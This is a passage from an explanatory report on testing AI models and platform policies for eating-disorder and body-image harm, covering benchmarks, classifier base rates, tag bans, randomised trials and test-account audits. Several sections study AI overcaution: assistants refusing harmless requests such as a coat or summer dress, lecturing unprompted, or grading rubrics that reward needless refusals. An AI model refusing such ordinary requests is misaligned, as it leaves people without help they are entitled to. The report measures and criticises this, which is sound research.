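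Many of the tests should be multi-turn conversations, like the repeated requests for a slimmer model described earlier. Testers can record the turn at which the assistant first breaks the policy. They should also try each request in search, image generation and photo editing, because these may run on different software. For search, they need to grade the whole page of results, because twenty nearly identical bodies can break a rule about variety even if each picture is acceptable on its own.

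Testers can check whether an assistant protects some people better than others by sending the same request from user profiles that differ in only one detail, such as age, sex, body size or a disclosed illness. The study of forum questions described earlier could not fully separate a user's size from the danger they were in, because every very thin user also wanted to be thinner.

At least three clinicians should grade a sample of the answers independently, and they shouldn't all be eating disorder specialists. A doctor who treats diabetes may accept a meal plan that an eating disorder specialist would reject, and testers should report how often such disagreements occur. A language model can grade the rest, provided the testers also report how closely its grades match the clinicians'. Winecoff and Klyman also recommend designing tests with people who are well established in recovery. They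 warn that published test prompts could show people how to get harmful answers. Testers could publish their methods and results but share the prompts only with vetted researchers.

The test set also has to be large. An assistant that makes no mistakes in 20 independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 14%. After 300 tests without a mistake, the upper limit is about 1%.

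Testers need to check the live product as well as the model. *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports on a test of 86 child safety features on those four platforms. More than half were broken, hard to find or missing.

### What an early industry benchmark left out

A test set can also miss a risk because its developers defined the risk too narrowly. The safety benchmark mentioned earlier, which left out dieting advice and negative body image, was a trial version published in 2024 by MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) placed eating disorders under suicide and self-harm, and excluded disordered eating, such as fad diets, that doesn't result in serious harm. Winecoff and Klyman object that dieting advice and negative body image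 are both well-documented risk factors for eating disorders.

The category covered intentional self-harm and excluded actions "for which self-harm is not the desired result". This definition fits eating disorders badly, because someone who restricts food usually wants to be thin or to feel in control, and may not think of it as self-harm. A model could therefore do well in this category and still give harmful diet advice to anyone who asked for it.

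The next version, described in *AILuminate* (2025), has 12 hazard categories and separates health advice from suicide and self-harm. Diet advice fits better in this scheme, but a general health score still wouldn't show how a model answers people with eating disorders. The developers left tests that combine text with images to later versions.

### Counting needless refusals

Every set of results should report over-refusal, which means declining a harmless or useful request, alongside unsafe answers. Otherwise an assistant can improve its score just by refusing more. Suppose that one request in 200 is harmful. Assistant A answers 2% of the harmful requests unsafely and refuses 10% of the harmless ones, while Assistant B answers 4% unsafely and refuses 1%.

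| Per million requests | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 100 | 99,500 |
| Assistant B | 200 | 9,950 |

A benchmark that reported only unsafe answers would rank A first, because A gives 100 fewer of them than B. But A also makes about 90,000 more needless refusals, or roughly 900 for each unsafe answer avoided. That might be acceptable for pictures of emaciated bodies, which few people need, but it would be too many for questions about dinner.

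Grading rules can hide needless refusals. *NodeSyn* (2026), a paper on artificial test data, includes instructions for a language model that grades answers for self-harm and eating disorders. The grader labels each answer harmful, risky or safe, and has no label for a needless refusal. A safe answer must include "specific and immediate help resources". These rules suit requests from people in distress. But if testers applied them to a request for a coat, a refusal with a helpline number could count as safe, while a helpful page of coats would not.

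Testers should also count milder forms of over-refusal, such as answering a request for a wedding outfit with a lecture about diet culture or a question about someone's health. If an image generator draws a larger body than the user asked for without saying so, testers should record that too, even though the user received a picture.

General tests of over-refusal already exist. *XSTest*, published by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2023, includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running process. A version for lifestyle platforms could include requests for a slim-fitting suit, a drawing of a ballet dancer or a poster for an eating disorder charity.

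### Why weak signals justify only mild responses

Suppose that a platform receives 1,000,000 requests, 5,000 of them from vulnerable users. Its software correctly flags 80% of those 5,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These figures are invented, but the two rates would be respectable for software that has to infer vulnerability from a few messages.

| Requests | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
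|---|---|---|---|
| From vulnerable users | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| From other users | 49,750 | 945,250 | 995,000 |
| All | 53,750 | 946,250 | 1,000,000 |

As in the earlier anorexia example, most of the flags are wrong. Only 4,000 of the 53,750, or about 7%, are correct. Catching every vulnerable user would raise this only to 9%, because nearly all the errors come from the much larger group of users who are not vulnerable. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would help more, but 71% of the flags would still be wrong.

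If the platform refused every flagged request, it would refuse about 12 other people for each vulnerable user. Refusal would do more good than harm only if it helped the vulnerable user more than 12 times as much as it harmed each of the others, which is doubtful when the request is for a summer dress. If the assistant instead just didn't offer a thinner version, the other 12 users would lose almost nothing, so even a small benefit to the vulnerable user would justify this policy.

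A larger share of flags will be correct if the platform uses a stronger signal, such as flagging only people who say they have an eating disorder and ask for bodies to aim for. Suppose this catches just 20% of vulnerable users but wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the rest. Among a million users, 5,000 of them vulnerable, it would produce 1,000 correct flags and about 100 false ones. With 91% of flags correct, a refusal with an offer of support is much easier to defend.

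Companies can easily overlook this problem because they often test such software on equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. In a test with 1,000 of each, the original software would flag 800 users correctly and 50 wrongly. In the test, 94% of its flags would be correct, compared with 7% in use.

Real classifiers have similar weaknesses. *Tied In on TikTok* (2026) tested software that sorts eating disorder videos by type. When it labelled a video as promoting eating disorders, it was right 93% of the time, and it found 83% of such videos. It found 78% of the recovery videos, but only 49% of the videos it labelled as recovery content were correctly labelled, so a platform that used this label to choose videos for patients would be wrong about half the time. The 93% figure would probably be lower on an ordinary feed, where videos promoting eating disorders are much rarer than in a collection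 of videos about the subject.

### What happened after earlier restrictions

Past restrictions give some idea of how users respond to new platform rules. In 2012, Instagram blocked searches for some tags and added warnings to others. In the research mentioned earlier, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), people largely stopped using the banned tags but replaced the 17 restricted terms with altered spellings, about 40 for each term on average. Posts with the new spellings received 15–30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider eating disorder community.

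The university's headline, that banning words "makes it worse", goes further than these results. Average engagement per user can rise even as the audience shrinks. Suppose 50 casual users each give 5 likes and 50 committed users each give 15, an average of 10. If a ban drives away all the casual users, the average rises to 15, but the total falls from 1,000 likes to 750. The study does show that the ban failed to break up the community, and that counting posts with the banned tags would have made the policy look far more successful than it was.

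Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) examined more than two million Instagram posts and found that the altered spellings also became more frequent over time. Chancellor proposed letting people search for the terms but placing links to help organisations on the results page, or suggesting searches related to recovery. These ideas seem sensible but would need testing too.

TikTok tried a similar ban in 2025. After many videos promoting extreme thinness spread on the app under the tag SkinnyTok, the French digital minister, Clara Chappaz, complained to the European Commission. On 2 June a TikTok spokesperson announced that the company had blocked search results for the tag, according to Tubefilter (2025). Michigan Public reports that people who searched for it were sent to an eating disorder charity instead.

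An altered spelling soon appeared. A Marie Claire writer who searched for it found weight-loss videos and a page of products, though a later search brought up a supportive message. In January, Little (2026) reported in *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole* that TikTok had still recommended pro-eating disorder content to a test account run by Media Matters, a US media watchdog. In June, *SkinnyTok* (2026), in the Austrian newspaper Kurier, described the trend as still spreading.

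These reports show that the ban did not end the trend, but one journalist's searches and one test account can't show whether fewer people saw the videos. TikTok could find out by comparing how often users saw similar videos in search results and feeds before and after the ban, whatever their tags. Even that would miss people who moved to another app. In their review, Griffiths and colleagues conclude that much of the harmful content once found on Instagram and Facebook has moved to TikTok.

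Pinterest banned weight-loss advertisements in July 2021, but the figure it later published doesn't show whether the ban worked. Pinterest (2022) announced that worldwide searches containing "weight loss" were 20% lower in May 2022 than in July 2021, and said this showed the "true impact" such a policy could have. Both months came after the ban began, so the company didn't compare searches before and after it. Interest in dieting also varies with the seasons, and there was no comparison group. Pinterest didn't specify in the announcement whether the 20% refers to the number of searches or their share of all searches.

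People may also have changed their wording. Pinterest reported that searches for "healthy food motivation" were 13 times as common as a year earlier. This could mean that users had become less interested in losing weight, or that some now looked for diet content using more acceptable language. The increase may also represent few people if hardly anyone had searched for the phrase before.

A comparison group would have made the result much more informative. If Pinterest had introduced the ban in half its countries and searches had fallen by 20% there and 15% elsewhere, the best estimate of the ban's effect would have been a fall of about 5 percentage points. The ban may still have been right even if it didn't reduce searches, since a company can have other good reasons to refuse money from diet advertisers.

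### Trials that measure how people feel

The most convincing way to find out whether a policy makes people better off is to apply it to a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with the rest. Platforms constantly run such experiments to see which design gets more clicks, so they already have the tools. They would need to add one questionnaire on body satisfaction and another on disordered eating, both validated against clinical interviews or other established measures. Users should complete both before the change, a few weeks after it and again some months later.

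Clicks and time spent on the app are poor measures of whether a policy works. A distressed person who keeps looking at images of thin bodies counts as highly engaged, and a person who recovers may use the platform less.

Such a trial could detect effects that laboratory experiments would miss. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. If one user in 20 answered the questionnaires, the company would have to invite about 32,000 per group, a tiny share of Pinterest's audience. A greater danger than the low response rate is that the policy itself could affect who answers. If users annoyed by the policy ignored the survey, the policy group would look more satisfied than it was.

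No platform appears to have published a trial of this kind on idealised images. Showing varied bodies by default would be a good policy to test, because it is unclear how much this helps and neither group would be denied an established protection. The company should register its main measure in advance. It should also report results separately for people who were dissatisfied with their bodies at the start, since an average can hide harm to them.

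Some trials should not happen, such as the one described in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report on a confidential TikTok document. In 2021 TikTok changed its software to stop flooding people with harmful content, but kept about 15 million Americans, 10% of its US users, on the old version for up to a year to see whether the safer feed would make people use the app less.

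The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. According to the document, the protections "did not take effect on this user by design". TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. Almost 10% broke its rules, while 73% had themes that the rules allowed, such as sadness or mental health struggles. A test of whether the feed followed the rules would therefore have missed most of this material. *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* (Bell, 2026) reports that US senators demanded answers about the experiment. TikTok says it is committed to user safety.

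Nobody can know whether the newer feed would have saved him. The experiment was indefensible regardless, because TikTok had introduced the change to protect people, then withheld it from millions of them, including at least one minor, mainly to measure a commercial cost. But going without a comparison group is also risky, because a well-meant restriction can backfire without the company noticing.

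A trial is easier to justify when experts disagree about which version is better. All participants should keep the protections that already have good support, such as the refusal to create images of starved bodies as personal targets. An independent ethics committee should approve the plan and be able to stop the trial early if one group is doing worse. Researchers should get adults' consent before asking about their health, and a trial involving teenagers would need stricter safeguards and usually a parent's permission.

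In a staggered rollout, a company introduces a change in some places before others, ideally in random order, and researchers compare the places that have it with those still waiting. Because every place eventually gets the change, this method suits a policy that the company has already decided to adopt. However, the comparison ends when the last place joins, which may be too early to see any effect on disordered eating. A local event, such as a celebrity's weight loss or a new law, can also distort the comparison by affecting some places and not others. Where there is good evidence that a change prevents serious harm, even a temporary delay is hard to defend.

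### Audits with test accounts

Outsiders can't randomise a platform's users, but they can create accounts that pose as different people and record what each is shown. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, ran 36 accounts in France, Italy and Sweden, with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. The accounts collected 36,971 videos by scrolling and by searching for terms linked to harm. Depending on the country and age, 35–56% of the sampled search results were harmful. When the accounts went back to scrolling, the share of harmful videos returned to roughly its earlier level.

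That is weak evidence that one bad search does little to a feed, because the software scrolled on after a second or less and gave TikTok almost no sign that a video had held an account's attention. An audit that imitated a worried boy more closely had a different result. The campaign group behind the 41% figure, now apparently called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, used six accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland. Faisal (2026), in *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts Within Minutes*, reports that the accounts paused on and liked videos about appearance and muscle building during two hours of scrolling, and received 6,781 recommendations. By the second hour, a quarter of the recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules, according to the group's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*.

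Six accounts are too few to show what a typical boy sees, and the group uses its page to ask readers to lobby Congress. The audits measured different things, so their percentages aren't comparable. Together they suggest that a policy limited to searches would miss much of the problem, because a feed can respond to what people watch and like.

Audit results also depend on who judges the content. Saffari and Pierri had two native speakers per country grade 300 videos, then compared AI models with them. The best model's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was only 0.42. The same model found 3–12 percentage points more harm when it received whole videos instead of eight still frames and some text. An auditor who changed methods between audits could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement. The model also refused to grade about 1% of the videos, which tended to be the most explicit.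 Most importantly for body image, the study covered 13 kinds of harm, and sexually suggestive content was the most common, so its overall rates are weak evidence about thinness.

Test accounts spare real teenagers from exposure, but they still raise ethical problems. They usually break a platform's terms, and their likes may help spread harmful videos to real people. The automated TikTok audit in *AutoLike* (2025) reduced its effect on the platform by skipping advertisements and using an experimental design that could be reused. The people who grade the videos are exposed too. Saffari and Pierri warned their graders, all graduate students, that the material could be distressing, but didn't pay them for about five days' work each. Auditors of content showing extreme thinness should pay graders, limit their hours and avoid recruiting people likely to be vulnerable.

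The same method would work on an assistant. Auditors could fill one account's boards with very thin models and another's with models of varied body types, then ask the assistant for the same party dress from each account. They could run this test before and after a policy change. But an audit can't show whether anyone is better off, because test accounts have no real users whose bodies or moods could be affected.

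### Access to company data

Platforms hold the records of what real users saw, and outsiders usually have access to only some of them. Michigan Public (2026) described how researchers investigated claims that TikTok's new US owners were censoring political posts. The researchers found no support for systematic censorship in the public data, but they couldn't rule out that a small number of posts had been hidden, and they had no access to private messages. Conversations with an AI assistant are just as private, so outsiders would be even less likely to discover that its advice had become worse.

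The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study serious risks, and the European Commission can also investigate. In November 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act, partly because it hadn't adequately assessed how its feed could repeatedly show people similar content, including content about body image (The Brussels Times, *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks*, 2026). TikTok can still contest the finding.

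To study idealised images, researchers would need to know which pictures people received, in what order, and whether they came from a search, a feed or an image generator. These records could reveal a lot about someone's health even without their name, so researchers should work on the company's or a regulator's secure system and publish only group results. Asking people to donate their own records, as the TikTok study of patients did, solves the problem of consent, but those who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

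### Results that would count against a policy

A company should decide before a trial what result would make it change course. Otherwise it can present almost any result as a success. If reports of harmful pictures fall, it can say the policy is working, and if they rise, it can say users are getting better at reporting. The following are reasonable tests for some of the policies recommended earlier.

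| Policy | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Varied bodies by default | Body satisfaction doesn't improve, or falls among people who were dissatisfied at the start |
| No reshaping of bodies in photos | Users reshape as many photos as before in other apps, and feel no better |
| A question after repeated requests for a thinner body | Users with eating disorders feel judged and become less willing to seek help |
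| Refusing to create boards of starved bodies as targets | Disordered eating gets worse among those refused than among similar users offered a different response |
| A switch to hide diet content | Diet content still reaches people who use it |

The company could settle the last of these with an audit. To test the policy on target boards, it should compare different ways of refusing requests for them, since creating the boards for a control group would be unethical.

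A trial that finds no difference counts against a policy only if it was large enough to rule out a worthwhile improvement. Suppose a company decides that an improvement of less than 0.05 standard deviations would not justify the inconvenience to users. If the trial estimates an improvement of 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.04, the policy has failed by that standard. If the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.17, the company has learned very little and needs a larger trial.
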